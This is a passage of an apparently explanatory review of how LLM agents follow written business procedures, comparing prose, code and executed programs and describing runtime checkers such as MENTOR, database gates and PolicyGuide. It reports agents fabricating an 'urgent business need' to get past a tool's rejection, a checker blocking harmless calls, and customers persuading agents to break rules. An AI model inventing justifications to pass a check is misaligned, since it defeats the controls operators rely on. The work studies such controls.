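Li, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-as-Pseudocode*, examined which part of a structured format helps. They converted a library of prose skills into a format with two parts. A pseudocode "contract" lists a skill's inputs, outputs and conditions, and an action template gives the exact command, such as "heat {obj} with {appliance}". GPT-4o mini attempted 134 ALFWorld games three times with each version. It won 82 of 402 attempts with the converted skills and 47 with the prose.

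To find out why, they removed parts of the converted version and ran the 134 games once for each variant:

| What the agent read | Games won |
|---|---|
| Contracts and templates | 30 |
| Templates without contracts | 25 |
| Prose cut to the same length | 18 |
| Full prose | 16 |
| Contracts without templates | 13 |

Without the templates, the pseudocode contracts did slightly worse than prose. Most of the gain seems to have come from the templates, because some of the prose used wording that the game doesn't accept, such as "put X in/on Y" where the command is "move X to Y". Shortening the prose made little difference. This fits the flight-booking example, where the code had the wrong tool names. A workflow for the refund desk should probably use the exact name issue_refund, whatever format the workflow is in.

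The evidence for newer models is thin. GPT-5-Codex solved 3 of 10 coding tasks with the converted skills, 2 with the prose and 4 when it could browse the full original library. Ten tasks are too few to tell whether these differences are due to chance.

### The wording of a single rule

Sentence structure can matter as much as format. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session. The rule required a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed, and a session complied only if none was missing. Each agent attempted 86 tasks three times with each of four wordings of the rule.

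| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order ("Add the comment…") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Condition ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify…") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

All three models followed the condition less often than either kind of order. Sonnet 5 was much more sensitive to the wording than Opus 5. Adding a reason lowered Sonnet 5's compliance but raised GPT-OSS-120B's. A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never complied.

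By this evidence, "Call request_approval before any refund above $200" might work better than "If a refund is above $200, call request_approval". But Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per wording, and they excluded sessions in which the agent changed no function, so the condition was always true. The result therefore concerns phrasing, not whether agents can judge a real condition. It's unclear whether the "if" lines in pseudocode or the labels in a flowchart have the same weakness.

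The layout of the file seems to matter less. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used a similar marker rule in 1,650 sessions, most with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no detectable effect from the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position, the number of files or a contradictory instruction in another file. The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and number of files.

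### Choosing a format that people can maintain

Because the differences in success are so small and unstable, it makes sense to choose a format that suits the people who will edit the workflow. Xiao and colleagues note that anyone can edit text but may struggle to find the right passage in a long document, that code requires programming skills, and that a flowchart can be edited visually. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) makes a similar case for graphs, using a spreadsheet example. Adding "always preserve formulas" to a prose skill may fix one failure but break tasks that require replacing a formula. In a graph, the editor can attach that rule to the branch where it applies.

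## Workflows executed by a program

In FlowBench's code format, the model reads the workflow but still chooses every action, so it can skip a line. If a computer runs the code instead, the program handles the control flow (the sequence, branches and loops) and calls the model only for steps that need it.

### The refund desk as a program

Here is the refund workflow in simplified Python, this time for a computer to run:

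```
def refund_desk(message):
    # The only model call
    order_number = ask_model("Which order does the customer want refunded?", message)

    order = find_order(order_number)
    if order is None:
        return "We could not find that order."
    if days_since(order.delivery_date) > 30:
        return "The 30 days have passed."
    if order.price > 200:
        if request_approval(order_number, order.price) != "yes":
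            return "The manager did not approve the refund."
    issue_refund(order_number, order.price)
    return "We have refunded your order."
```

Finding the order number in a message takes a model, because customers write in their own words. The other steps are lookups, comparisons and tool calls, which don't need one. For the $240 coffee machine, the program always calls request_approval and pays only if the manager approves, however persuasive the customer's message is.

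The program can still refund the wrong item while following all three rules if the model returns the wrong order number. It also has no branch for a customer who wants to exchange the machine or get half the price back because of a scratch.

### Workflows that a model writes as code

Companies were running programs like this before LLMs existed. Robotic process automation moves data between applications according to fixed rules that people write. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 build such workflows from a written request. GPT-4 wrote the order of steps in Python, testing the code as it went, and passed information between steps in JSON, a text format for structured data.

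Where fixed rules weren't enough, GPT-4 could insert two kinds of model call. A DataAgent does a piece of work, such as writing a report, and returns the result. A ControlAgent picks one of several listed branches:

option ← ControlAgent(task, input, [option₁, …, optionₙ])

Ye and colleagues demonstrated one workflow, in which a ControlAgent read the description of a business line and classified it as serving consumers or companies. If it served consumers, the program posted the profit to a chat channel; otherwise, a DataAgent wrote the manager an email with suggestions. Both runs they show worked, but they reported no success rates, so the experiment established only that the idea was feasible.

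In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write the workflow code once. Automated checks tested the code's security, syntax, execution and accuracy before it went into use. On 400 problems that required choosing a function and filling in its arguments, the code completed 96% without calling a model again. Writing it took 9,600 tokens, about as many as Claude would use to handle 17 requests directly. Over 1,000 requests, the code used 57 times fewer tokens than direct handling would.

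Reading scanned invoices required a model for each document. A fixed program that called the model to extract the fields made the control flow predictable, but it got 80.0% of the key fields right, the same as calling the model directly.

### An instruction has a probability, a loop doesn't

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model shouldn't control a workflow whose structure is already known. Because a model samples its output from a probability distribution, an instruction in a prompt only makes the right next step more likely, while a loop in a program runs as written.

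Their example is a task to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model that controls the steps itself might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop visits each page exactly once, and the model only has to write the summaries.

Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a run, so better models reduce the program loop's advantage but don't eliminate it. The loop matters most in long tasks and for rules that a company must never break. For other procedures, the model may be reliable enough. Dennis and colleagues, whose agent followed a long insurance procedure given as text, concluded that prompting makes orchestration by a program obsolete.

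Running the control flow in a program also keeps the context short. In the design by Qi and colleagues, each model call receives the details of the calls that contain it, but only a summary of the calls that have finished. Its context grows with the depth of nesting rather than the number of steps, whereas an agent that runs its own loop usually keeps its whole history in context.

Qi and colleagues built a computer-use agent this way and tested it on three domains of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of tasks, compared with 80.4% for the best earlier system and 72.1% for Sonnet 4.6 without the program. Their agent was limited to 15 steps and the others to 100. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of control flow, because the other scores came from a public leaderboard and the systems differed in many ways. A "step" may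 also cover more work in one system than in another.

### The same rules in code and in a prompt

A program may beat an agent only because its author put more knowledge into it. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this effect from that of running the workflow as a program. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips under budgets and other constraints. Their program ran the workflow and called Claude Sonnet 4 for bounded tasks, such as choosing a restaurant. To prevent repeat visits, it removed restaurants already used from the options.

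The program's plans met every constraint 35.56% of the time, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, the best competing system, and 10.40% for ReAct. Qiu and colleagues then gave the competitors the program's rules as text and compared all the systems on 100 tasks. ReAct scored 17.0, ATLAS 24.5 and the program 37.2. They attribute the remaining gap to enforcement, since every system now had the same rules.

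That explanation is plausible, but the published numbers are too inconsistent to show how large the effect is. Qiu and colleagues describe the scores on the 100 tasks as the average share of constraints met. By that measure, ReAct's results in the main test would come to about 62 even without the added rules. Qiu and colleagues also count only 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, yet report that 54% of the plans satisfied all of those rules.

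The program also broke more of the users' explicit requirements than ATLAS did (336 against 265). A program enforces only the rules in its code, and Qiu and colleagues say that adding explicit checks for these requirements would close the gap.

One of their working systems shows why enforcement can be worth the effort. It diagnoses servers that run out of memory, partly by taking a snapshot of the memory, which briefly freezes the server. The program blocks the snapshot while the server is still handling users' requests. Such snapshots had caused about six incidents per quarter, and there were none after the block was added. The workflow uses the model in only two steps, to explain the likely cause and to suggest a fix.

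### Hierarchical task networks

A program can also control the order of work while leaving more of each step to the model. A hierarchical task network breaks a task into ordered subtasks, and breaks those down further until the agent can do each one directly. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, used one as follows:

1. The program expands the first task, such as "process user request", until it reaches a subtask that needs no further division.
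2. The model works on that subtask by reading and writing files.
3. When the model considers the subtask finished, another model call checks the result against a written condition.
4. If the result passes, the program moves to the next subtask. Otherwise, the model receives feedback and continues.

The program fixes the order of the steps, but a model still judges whether each one is complete. Hsiao and colleagues tested open models with 20, 70 and 120 billion parameters in four domains: booking travel, finding a recipe for a list of ingredients, stacking blocks, and moving units around a map. The table shows the two domains where the agent used external tools.

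| Task | Model | No network | Network written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flights and a hotel | Nemotron 70B | 0% | 11.6% |
| Two flights and a hotel | GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 39.5% |
| Recipe | Nemotron 70B | 50% | 80% |
| Recipe | GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 25% |

In the block-stacking task, the network kept GPT-OSS-120B's success rate at 70% where it otherwise fell below 5%. GPT-OSS-20B with a network beat the 120B model without one on that task and on one of the harder versions of the map task. Networks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped, but results were mixed when compared with networks written by people.

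Part of the gain came from an odd weakness of GPT-OSS-120B. Without a network, it often reread the same two files, never took notes and ran out of steps. Hsiao and colleagues found that adding "have notes on the request and problem specification" to the goal could reduce this problem on tasks such as block stacking. The smaller model therefore overtook a larger one whose weakness was partly fixable. The recipe and travel tests were also small, with 20 and 43 problems.

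### ARTIC: turning a written workflow into an enforced one

Most companies have their procedures in prose, and someone has to turn them into programs. ARTIC, which Xu and colleagues compared with original and rewritten workflow text, automates this. An LLM converts the prose into steps and lists the named results, or "artifacts", that each step reads and writes. A Python program determines the next step, and a separate agent performs each step with only the artifacts it needs.

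In one ARTIC example, a medical workflow sends patients to complex care if they have a high risk score or a recent acute episode. An agent reading the full text may misread "or" as "and", or rely on the doctor's referral message instead of the hospital records. ARTIC gives the step only the risk score and the records, and encodes the "or" in the program.

The compiler also measures how many branches and how much information each step involves, and splits the demanding steps. It then checks in three ways that the result is faithful to the source. Ordinary code looks for missing inputs, an LLM compares small parts with the source, and LLMs simulate both the source and the compiled workflow on test cases to find disagreements. Without these checks, success fell by 16 points.

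Xu and colleagues tested four versions of each workflow on 488 cases from 11 domains: the original text, a skill rewritten by an LLM, ordinary Python written by a coding agent, and ARTIC's compiled workflow. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-235B for seven of the domains and the average across all 11.

| Domain | Text | Rewritten skill | Plain code | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical referrals | 40% | 56% | 8% | 76% |
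| Customer service | 64% | 90% | 48% | 92% |
| Referral abuse, version 2 | 36% | 64% | 82% | 100% |
| Patient intake | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Video annotation | 32% | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| Business verification | 48% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Warehouse inspection | 80% | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of 11 domains | 60% | 76% | 72% | 85% |

ARTIC had the best average with all three models tested, but with each model, plain code matched or beat it in the same six domains: patient intake, video annotation, business verification, warehouse inspection, order fulfilment and the first version of referral abuse. Xu and colleagues found that the plain code often used simple heuristics such as keyword matching, which suit simple rules.

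ARTIC's average lead over plain code falls from 10–13 points to 4–7 when the medical domain is excluded, so an ordinary script may be enough for simple procedures.

ARTIC's advantage over text was larger when the agent had to succeed repeatedly. On the 25 medical cases, the probability of succeeding in all ten runs (pass^10) was about 72% with the compiled workflow and 16% with text. Compiling a workflow took a median of under five minutes in the ten non-medical domains, and cost less than $3 on average. Most of the agents that executed the workflows were cheaper models, so the gains could be smaller with the strongest models.

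Automatic conversion isn't always this successful. Two earlier systems averaged 0% and 32% on the same 11 domains, partly because some of their workflows didn't run. *NormCode Canvas* (Guan, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that its compiler is reliable only for plans with a clear sequence, and that people still need to write or correct plans with more open-ended control flow. In its finished workflows, 60–70% of the steps run without a model.

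### FlowAgent: letting the model leave the path

A fixed sequence can be awkward in conversation because someone booking a hospital appointment, for example, may switch hospitals halfway through, ask about a symptom, or refuse to answer a question. Shi and colleagues designed FlowAgent to let the model respond in such cases while a program prevents certain mistakes.

Its procedure language combines pseudocode with plain text and lists what must happen before each action. For example, check_hospital must come before check_department, and the model must attempt a booking before telling the customer the result. Two kinds of controller use this list. One runs before the model decides and tells it which actions aren't available yet. The other checks the model's decision, rejects an action whose preconditions aren't met, and makes the model try again.

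If a customer says "just tell me the result" before the booking, the second controller blocks the answer. If the customer wants a different hospital, the model can go back and check that one. The model has more freedom than in the refund program because the controllers don't set the order of every step.

Shi and colleagues compared FlowAgent with agents that read the workflow as text, code or a flowchart. They tested ordinary requests and unexpected ones, such as when a user changes their mind. The table shows session success for GPT-4o with the workflow as plain text and with FlowAgent.

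| Conversations | Text, ordinary requests | FlowAgent, ordinary requests | Text, unexpected requests | FlowAgent, unexpected requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.0% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 3.3% | 7.2% |

FlowAgent roughly doubled the success rate on unexpected requests and made much less difference on ordinary ones. Its success rate still fell by more than half on every set of conversations when requests were unexpected, a decline Shi and colleagues describe as slight. Success on the ordinary conversations measures only whether the customer reached the goal, although they present these conversations as a test of compliance.

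In a separate test with unexpected requests, they removed the controllers one kind at a time. On the in-house conversations, success fell from 57.3% to 55.7% without the controllers that reject actions, and to 43.8% when they also removed the controllers that give advice. Most of the benefit there came from advice, which the model could ignore. On SGD, most of the loss came from removing the controllers that reject actions. The full system scored much higher in this test than in the main one, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

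### Cases the author did not foresee

Fixed control flow prevents skipped steps because the model can't change the path, but it fails on unforeseen cases for the same reason. In ScienceWorld's simulated experiments, the program built by Qiu and colleagues solved 17 of 30 tasks and a ReAct agent solved 13. Both failed at the plant-growing and genetics tasks, which require discoveries that a fixed procedure can't anticipate. Qiu and colleagues recommend general agents for open-ended problems, and Qi and colleagues make a similar exception for exploratory work.

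A program can also do worse than the original text on a familiar task that depends on judgement. In warehouse inspection, both plain code and ARTIC scored exactly 50% with all three models, while Qwen3-235B scored 80% from the original text. The identical scores suggest that something in the executed workflows determined the result, regardless of the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a workflow doesn't supply judgement.

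One reply to this objection is that the drawbacks of flexibility outweigh its benefits when a task has clear stages. Lwin and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, using the same models, prompts and tools and changing only what controlled the order of steps. The task was to translate programs into Python from COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use. A run succeeded if the translated program passed all its tests.

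| Model | Success, fixed order | Success, model in control | Tests passed, fixed order | Tests passed, model in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 91.8% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 87.2% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

With the model in control, slightly more programs worked fully, while the fixed order passed slightly more individual tests and had somewhat better worst cases. The clearest difference was in token use, with the fixed order using up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For this task, the reply holds for token use but not for the rate of complete success.

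A program can also give the model limited control by asking it to choose between branches, as ProAgent does, or to decide which stage runs next, as Qi and colleagues suggest. Someone still has to foresee the options. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) goes further by placing agents around an existing workflow engine. The engine keeps the required order of activities, but an agent can deviate during a run if written policies permit it. This moves part of the problem into the policies, which the agent has to interpret correctly.

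None of these studies directly measures how well a fixed program handles unexpected requests. Shi and colleagues tested such requests with FlowAgent but not with a fixed program, though they argue that one would need many extra branches. The other studies ran programs but gave them tasks within the intended workflow. FlowAgent's results show that partial enforcement can help when customers depart from the workflow, but no study has tested the claim that it is more flexible than a fixed program.

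Many companies accept the restriction. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of the 20 deployed systems it examined in detail used predefined workflows. In its survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. Similarly, the refund program could use an additional model call at the start to recognise requests for anything other than a full refund and pass them to an employee.

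## Checking each action against a procedure manual

Programs that fix the whole order of steps prevent skipped steps but handle unexpected requests poorly. Another approach lets the model choose its own actions, while separate software checks each one against the company's procedure manual, or standard operating procedure (SOP), before it runs. How much this check can help depends on how often agents break the manual when they have only read it.

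### How well agents follow a manual unaided

Three benchmarks measure how well models follow written procedures. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether customer-service agents make the required checks before they act. The similarly named *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, tests whether agents reach the right result by following industrial procedures. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models find the right branch in long business instructions. The table shows the best average among models that attempted every task.

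| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as correct | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench, first version | 663 in 5 domains | No forbidden action, correct final database, every required check made | GPT-4o, 69% |
| SOP-Bench | 2,411 in 12 domains | Final answer matches the reference | Claude 4 Opus, 72% |
| SOP-Maze | 397 in 23 scenarios | Answer matches the reference | DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, 33% |

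In each SOPBench task, a user asks the agent for one action that it may take only under certain conditions. To book a driving test, for example, the applicant must be old enough, be eligible for the test and choose a valid time slot. The researchers varied which conditions hold, so the agent should grant some requests and refuse others. They wrote each rule both as text for the agent and as code that determines the correct outcome. A separate graph records which checks must precede which actions, so an agent fails if it reaches the correct outcome without making the required checks. One example at the refund desk would be refunding an eligible order without looking up the delivery date.

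The first version of SOPBench, *AgentOrca*, reported in early 2025 that most models passed 30–50% of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in healthcare fell to 25% when users tried to persuade it to break a rule. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it acts, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only domain in which the researchers tested it. The current version has grown to seven domains and 167 tools.

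Newer models do much better on these tasks. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) ran open models five times on each of 51 banking and 39 healthcare tasks from AgentOrca. The probability of succeeding in all five runs (pass^5) was 82% in banking and 87% in healthcare for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, compared with 37% and 23% for the older, smaller Qwen3-8B.

SOP-Bench uses procedures that industry experts wrote, with tools and data that an AI model generated and people checked. Its first version (2025) reported average success rates of 27% and 48% for two agent designs. In the 2026 version, the best average was 72%, but the best result in each domain ranged from 58% for verifying businesses to 100% for registering patients. Newer models weren't always better. In a ReAct agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 63%, nine points below the older but larger Claude 4 Opus.

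### What agents get wrong

SOP-Maze tasks have no tools. The model reads about 5,000 tokens of instructions and a customer's words, and must answer in a fixed format. A wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.2 points, so the top score of 46 out of 100 overstates how often answers were correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 got only 132 of the 397 tasks right. But Wang and colleagues chose inputs that had caused trouble for business users, so success on ordinary requests would probably be higher.

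The researchers sorted DeepSeek's wrong answers by cause, and one answer could have several:

- 177 took a wrong branch or skipped a step. The models' written reasoning showed that they often assumed a condition was already satisfied and moved on.
- 166 misread the conversation. One customer threatened to complain and later said "I'll let it slide this time", but models still recorded a complaint.
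- 60 contained an error in arithmetic or time.

The first kind includes the coffee machine mistake, in which a refund was paid without approval. Models also tended to apply a general rule when the manual gave priority to a more specific one.

Extra tools give an agent more ways to go wrong. Nandi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a procedure for annotating videos, giving it either the six tools it needed or those six plus 20 irrelevant ones. It succeeded 37% of the time with six tools and 21% with 26.

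### A scorer that ignored tool arguments

SOP-Bench counts some runs as successes even though the agent made a mistake. In the patient-registration procedure, the agent looks up facts such as a patient's insurance status, then passes them to a tool called registerPatient. The benchmark's version of this tool ignores its inputs and returns the stored correct result for that patient. The scorer doesn't check the inputs either, so an agent can look up the insurance status, pass on a different one and still be scored as successful.

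Anand and colleagues found this while studying runs by small open models. In 68% of the Qwen3-8B runs and 48% of the Llama 3.1 8B runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the model had passed registerPatient values that didn't match the lookups. Stronger models with perfect scores in this domain may have made similar errors, though they probably copy values more reliably. The scorer ignores arguments in the other domains too, so SOP-Bench measures completion much better than compliance. Anand and colleagues left it out of their main results for this reason.

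### Rules about order, written in temporal logic

MENTOR, the system that Anand and colleagues built, turns a manual into rules that a program can check before each tool call. Their main example is an agent that books business trips under a short manual:

1. Check the distance before any booking.
2. Do not book a flight for a distance below 500 km.
3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

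Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about the order of events. In LTL, rule 1 becomes

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)

- x and y are the origin and destination of the trip.
- booked_train(x, y) is true when the agent calls the train-booking tool for that trip. The other two names work the same way for booking flights and checking distances.
- ∨ means "or".
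- ¬ means "not", so everything before the W says that the agent books neither a train nor a flight.
- W means "weak until". What stands before it must stay true until what follows becomes true. If the agent never checks the distance, the ban on booking lasts for the whole run.

The formula applies to each trip separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. KnowAgent's transition rules couldn't make this distinction.

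Rule 2 depends on the result of a call:

G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y))

G means "at every step from here on", and the arrow means "if … then". Once a check returns a distance below 500 km, the agent is not allowed to book a flight for that trip.

An agent could obey both formulas by checking the distance and then stopping. MENTOR therefore also requires F(booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y)), where F means "at some point before the end", so the agent must successfully book a train or a flight. Until it does, MENTOR blocks the call that ends the task, up to a limit that prevents endless runs.

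### Rules about arguments

Rule 3 concerns the class of the ticket, which is an argument of the booking call and could in principle be any text. MENTOR writes it as a constraint on the arguments a of a flight booking:

a[class] = business → business_allowed(h, x, y)

Here h is the history of the run, and business_allowed is true only if the history shows both an urgent reason and a full economy cabin. A program called a constraint solver checks the proposed arguments. If they fail, the solver searches for values that would pass, such as "economy".

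The $200 rule could be written equally well in this form or as an RPMS precondition. RPMS only puts the condition in the prompt, where the model can ignore it, whereas MENTOR blocks calls that break it.

### Turning the rules into blocks and advice

Another program converts the temporal formulas into a graph. Each node represents what the manual still requires at that point in the run. The agent's calls and their possible results have separate links, because the agent can't control results such as whether a flight is full. At each node, the program marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule or leads to a point where the agent can no longer avoid breaking one. It marks a call as making progress if it helps fulfil an outstanding duty.

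Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule about distances and suggests check_distance for Toronto and Chicago.
2. The agent tries another booking, and MENTOR blocks it too.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km. Flights are now allowed.
4. The agent tries to book business class. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same booking in economy.
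5. The agent books an economy flight. The duty is fulfilled, so the agent may finish.

A safe call that makes no progress still goes through, but the agent gets a reminder of what it has left to do. The agent can choose any safe call in any order, whereas a fixed program sets the steps in advance.

Requests and some tool results are ordinary text, so the process still needs an LLM, called the labeler, to turn them into data such as "class = business, urgent = false". The program then applies the rules to that data.

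### Feedback as text or as changed probabilities

MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. The simpler way is to return the block and the suggestion as text in the tool's result, which the model reads before its next call. This works with any model, but the model can ignore the suggestion and repeat the blocked call.

The other way changes the probabilities from which the model picks its next token, but only while it is writing a tool call. With p(τ) as the model's own probability for token τ, the new value is

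- 0, if the token can only lead to unsafe calls,
- p(τ) + η·b, if the token continues a call that makes progress,
- p(τ), otherwise.

The harness then rescales the values to add up to 1. The constant η was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter b starts at 1 and rises at every step where the agent doesn't make the suggested call. In the Toronto example, the model at first cannot write the name of either booking tool, and check_distance becomes more likely. After the check, the agent could still repeat check_distance, but each repetition would make book_flight more likely at the next step.

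This method restricts each argument separately, so the model can still combine two individually acceptable values into a forbidden call. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call as well. Developers need access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and must adapt the method to each model's tool-call format.

Weak models benefited most from the changed probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B often repeated blocked calls when it received text, and on one set of tasks its pass^5 was 9% with text and 42% with changed probabilities. The stronger Qwen3.6 generally did better with text. On retail tasks, it scored 39% with text and 18% with changed probabilities.

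### Blocking without advice

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with systems that mainly block calls. AgentSpec checks calls against rules written in a special language and uses keywords to interpret text. DynaGuard has an LLM judge each call. The table shows single-run success on four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark by the same group, averaged over four open models. The operations domain covers tasks such as installing software under a security policy, and the retail and airline domains are adapted from τ²-bench.

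| Check | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| MENTOR, text feedback | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |

DynaGuard made agents less successful in every domain. In one airline run, it blocked 50 consecutive calls by Gemma 4, including harmless lookups, because the judge wrongly treated every call as needing the customer's confirmation. DynaGuard gives reasons for its blocks, but its judge sees only the calls that went through, so it can't detect when an agent is stuck.

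AgentSpec's rules came from the same translation process as MENTOR's, so better rules are unlikely to explain much of MENTOR's lead. In a test where the user asked for business class without an urgent reason, AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy. In five of the runs, the agent never booked a flight.

A message that only names the missing condition can also lead an agent to lie. In the same test, the booking tool rejected business class with a message that it required an urgent business need. Agents without a check often made up such a need and tried again. At the refund desk, "call request_approval first" is a safer message than "approval required", particularly if the refund tool has an argument where the agent can write that the manager approved.

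### How much MENTOR helps commercial models

Anand and colleagues also tested two small commercial models with text feedback. The table shows pass^5.

| Domain (tasks) | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail (57) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
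| Airline (44) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

GPT-5.4 mini improved by 14 to 27 points. Haiku 4.5 improved less, and its 3-point gain in retail is smaller than the standard error of about 6 points on each score. But its single-run success in retail rose from 29% to 41%, so MENTOR seems to have helped it solve more tasks in some runs, though not consistently.

Individual scores are also uncertain because Anand and colleagues report a pass^5 of 45% in one comparison and 28% in another for the same unaided Qwen3-8B on Operations. The gains across all eight pairs in the table are more convincing than any single gain. The tests leave out the strongest models of 2026, which may need less help.

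### Simple gates before a write

A company can get some of this benefit without temporal logic. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) places small hand-written functions, called gates, in front of tools that change data. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current database and returns "allow" or "reject" with a reason. It makes no model calls and cannot change anything itself. One of the four gates blocks an airline cancellation unless the reservation's fare, timing, insurance and flight status make it eligible.

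Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, where many tools carry out any well-formed call. In 78% of its failures, GPT-4o mini left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. With the gates, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a second experiment with 15 new runs per task. Pass^5 rose from 8% to 26%. For the newer GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment.

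The gates worked best against false claims by customers. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 without them. The gates succeeded because they read the database rather than the conversation.

A gate can also block calls the agent should make. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the agent should have made. The cancellation gate blocked 161, but none of those belonged to the correct solution. In a test of five candidate gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered success, while removing any of the other four raised it slightly. Some agents also failed to recover from a correct block. In one task, the gates repeatedly rejected the agent's calls, and it failed all five attempts.

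Gates did not help in τ²-bench's retail domain, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, partly because a badly written gate blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. The gates were also written using the same airline policy and tasks used for testing, so gains on new tasks could be smaller.

### Rules that no write triggers

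A check on write actions comes too late to enforce many rules. For example, when a telecom agent helps a customer fix a phone, the manual may require it to diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to change and confirm that the change worked. The customer carries out some of these steps, so the agent may skip one without making a call that the check would inspect.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) state formally in *PolicyGuide* that even a perfect checker can guarantee a compliant run only if it checks every action that could be the first breach of the procedure before the agent takes it. Once the agent commits a breach without a check, no later step can make the run compliant.

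PolicyGuide compiles a policy into a procedure graph. Whenever the customer sends a message, a second LLM, the verifier, follows the graph for each open request to the first step that the conversation and tool results don't yet satisfy, and tells the agent to do that step next. The verifier accepts facts about eligibility only if a tool has confirmed them, but it takes the customer's choices and consent from their messages. Code stores each request's position in the graph, so the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct it.

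Kang and colleagues compared this with their earlier system, PolicyGuard, in which an LLM checks only the calls that change data. The table shows pass^4 on τ²-bench, with GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the verifier.

| Domain (tasks) | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (114) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom (114) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

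The gain in telecom is consistent with its manual's focus on the order of steps. By the researchers' count, 54% of the manual's rules require steps in a certain order, compared with under 5% in the other two domains. The retail gains were not statistically significant.

The graph worked better in a verifier than in the agent's instructions. On 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 was 25.0% for the unaided agent, 32.5% with the graph in its instructions, 35.0% with a verifier that used the original policy, and 67.5% with a verifier that used the graph. When Kang and colleagues ran FlowAgent's controllers from the same graph, pass^4 on the telecom tasks was 35.0%. On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph in the agent's instructions lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%.

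Because τ²-bench doesn't score the order of steps, two of the researchers independently worked out the required order for the 40 telecom tasks. The unaided agent both succeeded and followed the procedure in 17.5% of runs, and the agent with PolicyGuide did so in 56.2%. More than a third of PolicyGuide's successful runs still broke the required order.

PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorised write after each customer message and gives advice, but then lets writes through until the next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and repeats the call will succeed. Its verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation, whereas MENTOR's most expensive labeler costs about one cent per task.

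### When the check itself is wrong

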